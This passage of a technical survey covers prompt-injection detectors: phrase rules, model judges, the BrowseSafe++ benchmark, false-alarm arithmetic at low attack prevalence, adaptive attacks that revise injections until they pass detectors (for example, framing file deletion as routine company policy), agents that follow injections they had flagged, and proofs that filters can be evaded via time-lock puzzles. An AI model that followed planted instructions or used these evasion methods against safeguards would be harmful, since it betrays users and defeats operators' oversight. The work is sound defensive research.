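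Phrase rules make this error much less often. Munirathinam's rules flagged only 0.9% of NotInject, since a harmless sentence may well contain "ignore" but rarely contains a whole attack phrase.

Training the main model to refuse injections can create similar shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding one trigger token to a harmless prompt raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%. It also reports that placing a harmless task late in the prompt raised the rejection rate from below 10% to as much as 90%.

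### A large model as judge

A model judge receives written instructions on what counts as an attack, often with a few examples, followed by the text to check. It returns a label or a score, sometimes with an explanation. The judge doesn't need training on injections because it relies on its general ability to read. An operator can change the policy by editing the prompt.

Rebuff's judge is a language model that returns a score between 0 and 1. In Gakh and Bahsi's test, GPT-3.5 in this role caught 91.4% of attacks but flagged 49.9% of harmless prompts. GPT-4o caught 86.8% and flagged 2.1%. The judge's instructions defined scores near 1 as likely attacks, but the scores were not calibrated to Rebuff's default threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, GPT-4o flagged no harmless prompts but caught only 63.8% of attacks.

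A judge is itself a language model reading the attacker's text, so the attack can work on it too. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered with a phrase the attack had requested, or revealed Rebuff's instructions, instead of returning a number. A small classifier can misclassify a text, but it can't follow instructions in the text because it only produces scores.

Judges are also slow and expensive. In Li and Liu's comparison, GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds per input, about 500 times as long as PIGuard, and its average accuracy was only two percentage points higher. Newer models have changed the absolute figures, but judges still cost much more to run.

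### BrowseSafe++ and its matched pages

The tests above mostly use attacks that researchers wrote, and often take the harmless texts from a different source. In the Mozilla.ai comparison, the attacks were in emails and tables while the harmless texts came from a collection of user prompts, so a detector could score well by recognising emails.

BrowseSafe++, published in October 2026 by Chen and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity and at Purdue and Rutgers universities, addresses both problems. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a live website that Perplexity's browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. In the other 6,488, it comes from an earlier benchmark. The researchers kept the wording of each injection but rewrote the page around it to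 protect privacy. Existing detectors and rules selected the original pages, so the dataset lacks injections that all of them missed.

Each page comes in four views because agents differ in what they read: the HTML source code, a plain-text version with simple formatting (Markdown), the outline that browsers provide for screen readers (the accessibility tree), and a screenshot. The researchers checked that the injection survived in every view. If it did not, they moved it elsewhere on the page or dropped the pair.

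They used 29,500 pairs to train a detector called BrowseSafe-Guard and kept 9,175 for testing. The text version has 0.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model but about nine times as many as Prompt Guard 2. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, training minimises

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here f(x) is the detector's raw score, where 0 means a 50% probability of an attack and higher means more likely.

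- **BCE(f(x⁺), 1)** is binary cross-entropy for the attacked page, log(1 + e^(−f)). It is large when the score is low, so it pushes the score up.
- **BCE(f(x⁻), 0)** is the matching term for the clean page, log(1 + e^f), and pushes that score down. The factor ½ averages the two.
- **Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))** compares the pages with each other. Softplus(z) is log(1 + e^z), which is close to z when z is large and close to 0 when z is very negative. The term is therefore small once the attacked page scores well above its clean copy.
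- **m** is the margin, the gap in scores that the detector should reach at a minimum. For text it is 0.5.
- **λ** sets how much the comparison counts relative to the first two terms, and is 0.75 for text.

Suppose the attacked page scores 2 and the clean page scores 1.5. The detector labels both pages as attacks, and the gap between their scores equals the margin. The first part of the loss is 0.91 and the comparison adds 0.52, for a total of 1.43. If training lowers the clean page's score to −1, the total falls to 0.28.

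The comparison term does not reward the detector for recognising a type of page. A shopping site's layout, for instance, appears in both copies, so if it raises both scores equally, the gap between them doesn't change, and only the injection can widen it.

The text detector is trained on the section of the page around the injection and the matching section of the clean copy. In use, the location of any injection is unknown, so the detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the page. Each view has its own threshold, set using pairs from the training portion.

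### Results across page views

Chen and colleagues compared the detector with 16 other models on 18,350 test pages. They gave the other models a written detection policy with instructions to prefer "safe" unless malicious intent was clear. The table lists F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, followed by the false-positive rate.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 (1.35%) | 93.26 (7.40%) | 92.98 (5.77%) |
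| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 (14.32%) | 91.30 (15.10%) | 91.55 (13.82%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 (20.99%) | 88.96 (21.21%) | 89.67 (19.13%) |
| Jev 1.13 | 89.17 (13.74%) | 86.98 (12.21%) | 89.08 (12.06%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 (4.03%) | 84.89 (3.77%) | 84.44 (4.84%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 (66.92%) | 71.80 (68.66%) | 72.61 (71.10%) |

GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were mostly false alarms. Its figures imply a recall of about 97% on HTML, but it flagged one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer clean pages and missed about a fifth of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25–30% of pages, including 18% of the clean HTML pages. If an application treated refusals as alarms, Fable 5.1's false-positive rate would be 20–24%, compared with 7–9% on the pages it classified.

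BrowseSafe-Guard had the highest F1 in every view and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19–181 for the frontier models. But the researchers trained it on the benchmark's training set, whose injections and rewritten pages came from the same process as those in the test set. The other models were given only the policy. The result shows that a small model can learn this kind of page very well, but not that it would beat GPT-6 Astra on a different collection. The injections are dated, so a harder test would train the model on earlier ones and test it on later ones. The researchers also tested the injections as they found them, without anyone revising them to get past the detector.

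Even on familiar material, the detector's false-positive rate was more than five times as high on Markdown as on HTML. With stricter thresholds, the rate was 0.83% on HTML and 0.88% on Markdown. Recall, estimated from the published F1, stayed at about 97% on HTML but fell to about 84% on Markdown. The loss of markup may again be the reason. Recall on Markdown fell by only 4 points for open commands to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14–16 points for injections that gave the agent a new role, offered it a supposed tool or overrode its preferences.

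In each view, a model also catches some attacks that it misses in the others. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B flagged 18.49% of the attacks it caught in only one of the three text views. Counting a flag in any view raised its recall to 87.68%, from 73.70% in its best single view. This also adds false alarms. The model flagged 34.95% of clean pages in the accessibility tree alone, so the combined false-alarm rate would be at least about that high.

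Screenshots were harder for most general models. The best of the four tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an F1 of 78.70, and GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.43 on its best text view to 37.53 on screenshots. A second version of BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on screenshots, reached 93.32 with a false-positive rate of 6.08%.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model that can recognise an injection will resist it. Fifteen models took two tests on the same attacked pages in Markdown. In the first, each model classified the pages, and in the second, it acted as a browsing agent with tools such as email and web forms and tried to complete the user's task. A separate model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the agent had followed the injection.

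The agents followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had flagged the page in the classification test. The fifteen models' average recall on Markdown was roughly 78%, estimated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates. The models therefore flagged the injections they followed nearly as often as injections in general, which suggests that recognising an injection did little to protect them.

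Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 15.83%, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. Llama 3.1 8B missed the injection and followed it on 18.95% of pages.

The test probably makes agents look more compliant than they would be in many products. It instructed them to finish everything without pausing for confirmation, and GPT-5.4 counted even a partial or unsuccessful attempt at the attacker's request as compliance. In the classification test, the model was prompted to look for injections. An agent working on a task has no such prompt and may never assess whether an instruction on the page is legitimate.

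A model's score as a detector is therefore weak evidence that it is safe as an agent. An application could run the same model twice, first to screen each page and then to do the task. Screening could block many of the injections the agent would otherwise follow, but with GPT-5.5 it would also block about one clean page in five.

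## False alarms when attacks are rare

Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard on a set of pages, half of which contained an injection. On the open web, the known share is closer to one page in 100,000. Even if a detector has the same recall and false-positive rate in both settings, its precision is far lower on the web because it has many more harmless pages to flag by mistake for each page with an injection.

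### Precision from Bayes' rule

Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are attacks. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input is an attack, given that the detector flagged it:

P(attack | flag) = P(flag | attack) × P(attack) / P(flag)

The left side is precision. On the right, P(flag | attack) is recall and P(attack) is prevalence. The detector can flag either an attack or a harmless input, so P(flag) is the sum of those two probabilities. This gives

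precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

On HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard had an accuracy of 98.30% and a false-positive rate of 1.35%. Half of the test pages were attacks, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean pages it correctly passed (98.65%). Recall was therefore 97.95%, and precision on the test was 98.6%.

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion web pages, or about eight per million. Rounding up to ten simplifies the arithmetic and slightly favours the detector. A million pages then contain 10 attacks and 999,990 harmless pages. On average, the detector flags 9.8 of the attacks and about 13,500 of the harmless pages, so only about one alarm in 1,400 is real.

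| Prevalence | Attacks flagged per million pages | Harmless pages flagged per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 489,750 | 6,750 | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,795 | 13,365 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 13,487 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 13,499 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 13,500 | 0.07% |

Better recall would hardly help. If the detector caught all ten attacks, one alarm in about 1,350 would be real. Only a lower false-positive rate makes much difference. For half of all alarms to be real, false alarms must be no more common than true ones, which requires

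FPR = recall × prevalence / (1 − prevalence) ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. BrowseSafe-Guard's rate is nearly 1,400 times as high.

Showing that a detector had reached this rate would also take a much larger test. The test had 9,175 clean pages, so even one false alarm would have meant a measured rate of 1 in 9,175. A detector that flags none of n clean pages could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A tester would therefore need roughly 300,000 clean pages with no false alarms.

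In the worked example, the false-positive rate comes from clean copies of pages that had contained an injection, while the prevalence comes from a general web archive. The false-positive rate on ordinary web pages might be higher or lower. The prevalence is also a minimum, because the phrase search missed injections in unfamiliar wording. If there were ten times as many injections, about one alarm in 140 would be real.

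Prevalence also varies by source. The 9,676 pages were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, so an agent that often reads one of those sites will meet far more injections than average. An attacker who targets one organisation can also raise the prevalence there. If one email in 100 to a company's support address contained an injection, and the detector worked as well on email as on web pages, 42% of its alarms would be real, so it could be useful for that mailbox but useless for filtering the web.

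### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer records for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a test result without considering how rare the condition is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

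A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considered a small site whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only 1 harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. But if it flagged 1 harmless event in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%, even if it caught every intrusion.

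Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms rather than by how well it recognises intrusions. Published tests of real detectors supported this. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for the site in the example, although the best of the detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to the required rate. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. AI agents could have the same effect as they read more pages.

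### Attack shares in published tests

Tests of AI detectors still use a far higher share of attacks than most operators would see. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of an attack in an agent's tool-call records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

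Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors and calculated what their precision would be if attacks were rarer. One detector used the tools an agent had called and features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. Its AUROC was 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. That precision depends heavily on how difficult the harmless sessions are. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of a deliberately difficult set, so precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were difficult.

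They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The monitor's input excludes the injected text. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the model. At its standard setting, it caught 90.0% of hijacked runs and flagged 17.3% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% when 2% of runs are hijacked. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88.3% of hijacked runs and flagged 3.8% of harmless ones, which raised precision to 32%.

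Text classifiers show the same drop. A classifier trained by Shire and Kim (2026) in *PIDS-Bench* had an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test set. Its precision falls from 89.3% when one input in ten is an attack to 7.0% when one in 1,000 is.

### False alarms on real web pages

Most matches in Google's first search of a web archive were harmless pages that explain prompt injection and so contain the same words as an attack.

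Shire and Kim tested their classifier on 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related topics, taken from public collections of conversations and instructions. The classifier flagged 31.4% of them. A simpler model based on word frequencies assigned an 85% probability of injection to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

Raising the threshold would not remove most of these false alarms. On a larger set that also included 600 prompts written for the test, 32.1% of the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher in one training run of the classifier. Adding 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data cut false alarms on the prompts written for the test from 48.1% to 0.1%. On prompts from the public collections, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%.

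Rules that match whole phrases can have a much lower false-positive rate. The search by Khodayari and colleagues flagged 20,350 of the 1.2 billion pages, and they confirmed injections on 9,676 of those, a precision of 48%. The other 10,674, which included tutorials, documentation and source-code examples, amount to about nine false alarms per million pages searched, so by the researchers' count the search met the 1-in-100,000 rate calculated above. They assumed that every match in a server's response headers was genuine, so the real precision may be lower. The search's recall is unknown.

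For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues collected pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read. They kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's language-model classifier had flagged and added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 regular expressions. After they removed duplicates, 1,092,957 candidate pages remained.

Three language models then judged twice whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. The researchers kept pages that got at least four yes votes out of six, which left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%. Later quality checks reduced these to the 32,187 in the benchmark.

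The 5.3% combines pages flagged by the classifier with a sample of pages that matched the expressions, so it is not the precision of any one detector, and it depends on the daily cap on that sample. The researchers did not report how many confirmed pages came from each source. If all of them came from the classifier, its precision would be roughly 10%, but if most came from the expressions, it would be much lower. Removing duplicates also makes the figure differ from what an operator would see, because operators have to deal with repeated alarms too.

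The models that confirmed the injections also make mistakes, and false confirmations matter more when real injections are rare. If the voting wrongly accepted 1% of the harmless candidates, about 10,000 of the 58,036 confirmed pages would not contain an injection. The voting could also have rejected real injections. Still, the figure suggests that most pages these methods flagged in real use were harmless, which fits what Google found.

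### The cost of a false alarm

Low precision can be acceptable if false alarms are cheap and attacks are expensive. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile on average if

precision × harm prevented > (1 − precision) × cost of a false alarm

When one alarm in 1,400 is real, blocking flagged pages is worthwhile only if the average attack stopped would have done at least about 1,400 times as much harm as a false alarm. If blocking a harmless page does ten cents' worth of harm to the user, the average attack would have to do about $140 worth. Most known web injections would probably do much less harm than that to a tool that only summarises pages, since many are pranks and models rarely follow them. An attack on an agent that can make payments could do more.

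*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about defences against impersonation and fraud. In its hypothetical case, a defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. The defence's precision is 8.3% when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and 47.6% when one in 100 is. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, because attacks may be more common among them. More false alarms may also be acceptable when the defence requires a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls.

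When an application blocks a page, the user loses whatever that page would have added to the answer. False alarms add up over a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless pages and each has an independent 1.35% chance of triggering an alarm, the agent has a 24% chance of losing at least one. Blocking a user's own prompt can be more frustrating. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's refusal by rephrasing, but a prompt that a detector blocks never reaches the model.

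For an agent using tools, one false alarm can stop the whole task. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for benchmark tasks with no attacks present, so every flag was a false alarm. Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in a customer-service simulation. If each flag had stopped the task, 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks and 80.3% of the customer-service tasks would have failed.

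Other detectors raised far fewer false alarms on the same outputs. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of the AgentDojo outputs, enough to stop 3.1% of tasks. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on inputs like those an agent reads, flagged none of the 339 outputs, though with a sample that size its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, or 90 false alarms in 10,000 tool calls. In a separate test, it caught 82.2% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

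Formatting also affects the false-alarm rate. When Liu removed the field names from the AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall at its default threshold.

If the alarms go to an analyst instead, the agent can continue, but the analyst has to investigate each one. In 1,000 sessions of which 20 are hijacked, the first detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested would raise 203 alerts, about 15 of them real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 34 hours. Another of their detectors, which reads the sequence of tool calls, would raise 58 alerts, about 14 of them real, and checking those would take under ten hours. At the web prevalence in the worked example, checking BrowseSafe-Guard's 13,500 alarms per million pages would take about 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

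Analysts may also stop taking the alarms seriously. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. An analyst might then ignore a real alarm even with enough time to check it.

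## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most of the recall figures so far come from attacks that nobody revised after a detector caught them. A patient attacker can try a text, see it fail and change it. When researchers have tested detectors against attacks revised this way, recall on a fixed collection has been a poor guide to how many the detector catches.

### Why the attacker has the easier job

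An operator has to choose a detector and a threshold before the attacks arrive. The detector then flags the same texts until someone retrains it or changes the threshold. In the meantime, an attacker with access to the detector, or to a product that runs it, can try different texts and keep one that passes. The detector has to catch every text that would have worked, because the attacker needs only one success.

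If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A defence that holds 99% of the time has about an even chance of failing within 69 attempts.

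The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked text doesn't help the attacker, and close variants of it will often fail too. In that case, the formula overestimates the attacker's chances, but it underestimates them if the attacker learns from each failure and improves later attempts. Targets also differ in difficulty, and those that survive the first few attempts are likely to be the harder ones.

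### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Three used prompting, three trained the model on known attacks, four were detectors that screen text, and two relied on information hidden from the attacker. The reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

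In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes a text, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to guide its next proposal. Against the four detectors, a language model wrote the proposals and a second model graded the results from 1 to 10. The search also received the detector's confidence score and its decision. It had a limit of 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo test cases, which combine a user's task with an attacker's goal.

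An attack success rate of 90% in this test means the search found at least one working text in 90% of cases, not that 90% of the texts worked. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a template supplied with AgentDojo, and Model Armor is a commercial detector from Google.

| Detector | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
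|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard blocked the fixed attack every time, but the search still got past it in 71% of cases. Prompt Guard made little difference even to the fixed attack, perhaps because it flags only explicit attempts to override instructions. The results for Protect AI leave out some attacker goals because the detector wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it. The query counts cover only successful searches, so they understate the effort needed for harder cases.

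Results also depended on the agent. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a detector. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases without a detector and in 49–81% with a detector. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would raise these rates.

The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered different models, defences and AgentDojo tasks. Participants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Together they beat every challenge, although they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

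With Prompt Guard running, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. Even at 1.0%, an attacker who made 100 independent submissions would have a 63% chance of at least one success. These rates are weak evidence of how well the detector works. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Prompt Guard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably because the people who worked on the two challenges differed in skill and effort.

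Participants and the automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, since up to several hundred of them could work on a scenario that the search tried only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

### Malicious requests that look like ordinary work

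Nasr and colleagues attribute the detectors' failures to the wording of the successful texts. Many were not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user. One that passed Protect AI's detector presented deleting a file as routine record-keeping under a company policy.

Real companies send notices like that. Whether this one is an attack depends on facts that aren't in the passage, such as whether the company has such a policy, who wrote the notice and what the user asked the agent to do. A threshold low enough to catch the notice would also catch many genuine ones, and the detectors in this test already blocked a lot of legitimate work. With Protect AI or PIGuard in place, the agent completed barely half as many user tasks as without them.

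A detector that also read the user's request could flag a file deletion that the user hadn't asked for. This context won't settle every case, because a user who tells an agent to deal with an inbox has asked it to act on other people's requests.

### Revising injections found on live websites

The attacks in AgentDojo are artificial. Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe-Adapt, a system that revises the injections in BrowseSafe++, most of which came from live websites. They tested it on 1,024 tasks with seven models acting as browser agents.

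Each task runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the pages, tools, files and messages that the agent needs. The first attempt uses the original injection. After each attempt, a program checks the agent's answer and any changes in the sandbox against a definition of success written in advance. If the attack failed, one language model reviews the run to work out why, and another revises the injection. It may change the injection's wording, formatting or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The sandbox then resets, and the process repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches 64 attempts.

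The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. Some goals required only a change to the agent's answer, and others required the agent to change something in the sandbox, such as a file or a message.

| Agent | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Answer goals | Goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
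| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

The success rate of the original injections barely predicts the success rate after revision. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 each resisted more than 99% of the originals, but revised injections succeeded on 65% of tasks against GPT-5.5, 79% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 95% against Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 5 was more vulnerable to the originals than any of these three models, but much less vulnerable than they were to the revised injections.

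The type of goal matters most for the two strongest models. Attackers could often distort GPT-5.5's answer, but they got it to change something in under a third of the relevant tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 in about one in thirteen. The overall rates are therefore a poor estimate of the risk that an agent will send a message or alter a file. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only with unrevised injections, so the adaptive results don't cover those models.

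These results also show that successive attempts are not independent. The original injections succeeded on 4.00% of tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Eight independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 28% of tasks, but the first eight attempts succeeded on 78.91% because revision improved the later ones. The next 56 attempts succeeded on only 69% of the remaining tasks, which suggests that those tasks were harder.

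### Proofs that some attacks can escape any filter

Two theoretical papers prove that, under certain conditions, no filter can separate harmful text from harmless text, so better training data or a larger classifier may not close the gap between detection and attacks.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge text by its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can always tell whether what a prompt describes is allowed. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real prompts and computers, which are finite, but Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is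 hard in practice too.

The second result covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the user may know how to decode the result while the filter does not. Suppose the filter allows some outputs and forbids others. The user can choose a code in which an allowed text stands for a forbidden one, and the model then outputs the allowed text. If the filter has to treat a coded text like its contents, it must forbid the allowed text too. The same argument applies to every other allowed text, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

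In a prompt injection, this would matter most for data theft, where planted text might make an agent send private information in coded form. The theorem doesn't limit a detector that catches the planted text before the agent follows it, or a filter that examines the input and output together. Glukhov and colleagues leave out methods that read a model's internal representations. They recommend access controls that keep untrusted inputs away from sensitive tools and data.

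In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their main theorem is that, for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a model and a way to write harmful prompts for it that such a filter cannot distinguish from the harmless ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The version they use is

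f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number and t sets the difficulty. "Mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r repeatedly, t times in all, and the proof assumes that extra processors do not speed this up. Whoever created the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

For example, take n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring r ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The shortcut first divides the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is also 16. With very large primes and a large t, repeated squaring can exceed the filter's time limit, while the shortcut stays fast.

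In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction using the puzzle's answer as the key. Encrypted data looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices a language model makes when generating text. This produces an ordinary-looking prompt. The target model recovers the encrypted data from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

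Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), even a filter more powerful than the model fails when the model and the attacker share a secret key, as they might if someone had planted a backdoor. A version with a public key requires public-key encryption. Another theorem covers filtering outputs, but it relies on a specially constructed model and definition of harm.

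No ordinary language model decodes hidden puzzles in this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses that first looked artificial have later caused real losses, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts in which thieves took more than $60 million. That is a reason to distrust any guarantee based on filtering alone, though it doesn't show how many attacks a filter will miss on an ordinary model.

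The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still use the untrusted model. But in prompt injection, the operator may trust the model and distrust only the web page, in which case the same model can screen the page before acting on it.

### Whether the 2026 results in cryptography affect the proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems, is false. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month. Neither paper on filtering assumes the hypothesis. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the result does not directly break existing encryption.

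Anthropic published another result in November that is closer to the assumptions Ball and colleagues make. A quantum computer could break the puzzle described above, but cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which they hope will resist quantum computers. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems with extra mathematical structure. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the company's statement that the algorithm beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than those in use. Three companion papers strengthen confidence in lattices without the extra structure, so a puzzle built on those would be slightly more trustworthy than before.

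Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to a 2 December statement by US agencies, AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the statement does not name the affected systems, so it is unclear whether any time-lock puzzle depends on them.

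A complete break of the cryptography would remove the support for one proof, but it would not make filtering reliable. The results of Glukhov and colleagues don't depend on cryptography, and neither does the shared-key result in its simplest form, in which the key is as long as the single instruction it hides. The texts that Nasr and colleagues describe were mostly readable English, and better code-breaking won't help a detector recognise a false company policy.

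### What detectors still achieve

Detectors can stop attackers who don't adapt, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them for that purpose as one part of a wider defence. Most injections found on the web so far are simple, so this protection is useful now.

Chen and colleagues measured how much a detector slows an attacker who adapts. They repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first and replacing flagged pages with a notice. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections.

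| | Without detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Average attempts per task | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

With the detector, the attacker needed about 75% more attempts on average, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. That could deter someone who pays for each attempt or risks losing an account, but not someone who can run the whole search automatically. The agent also failed to complete about one legitimate task in eleven with the detector, compared with one in 47 without it. A successful attack can be hard to notice because the agent may still complete the user's task, as it did in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in the sandbox.

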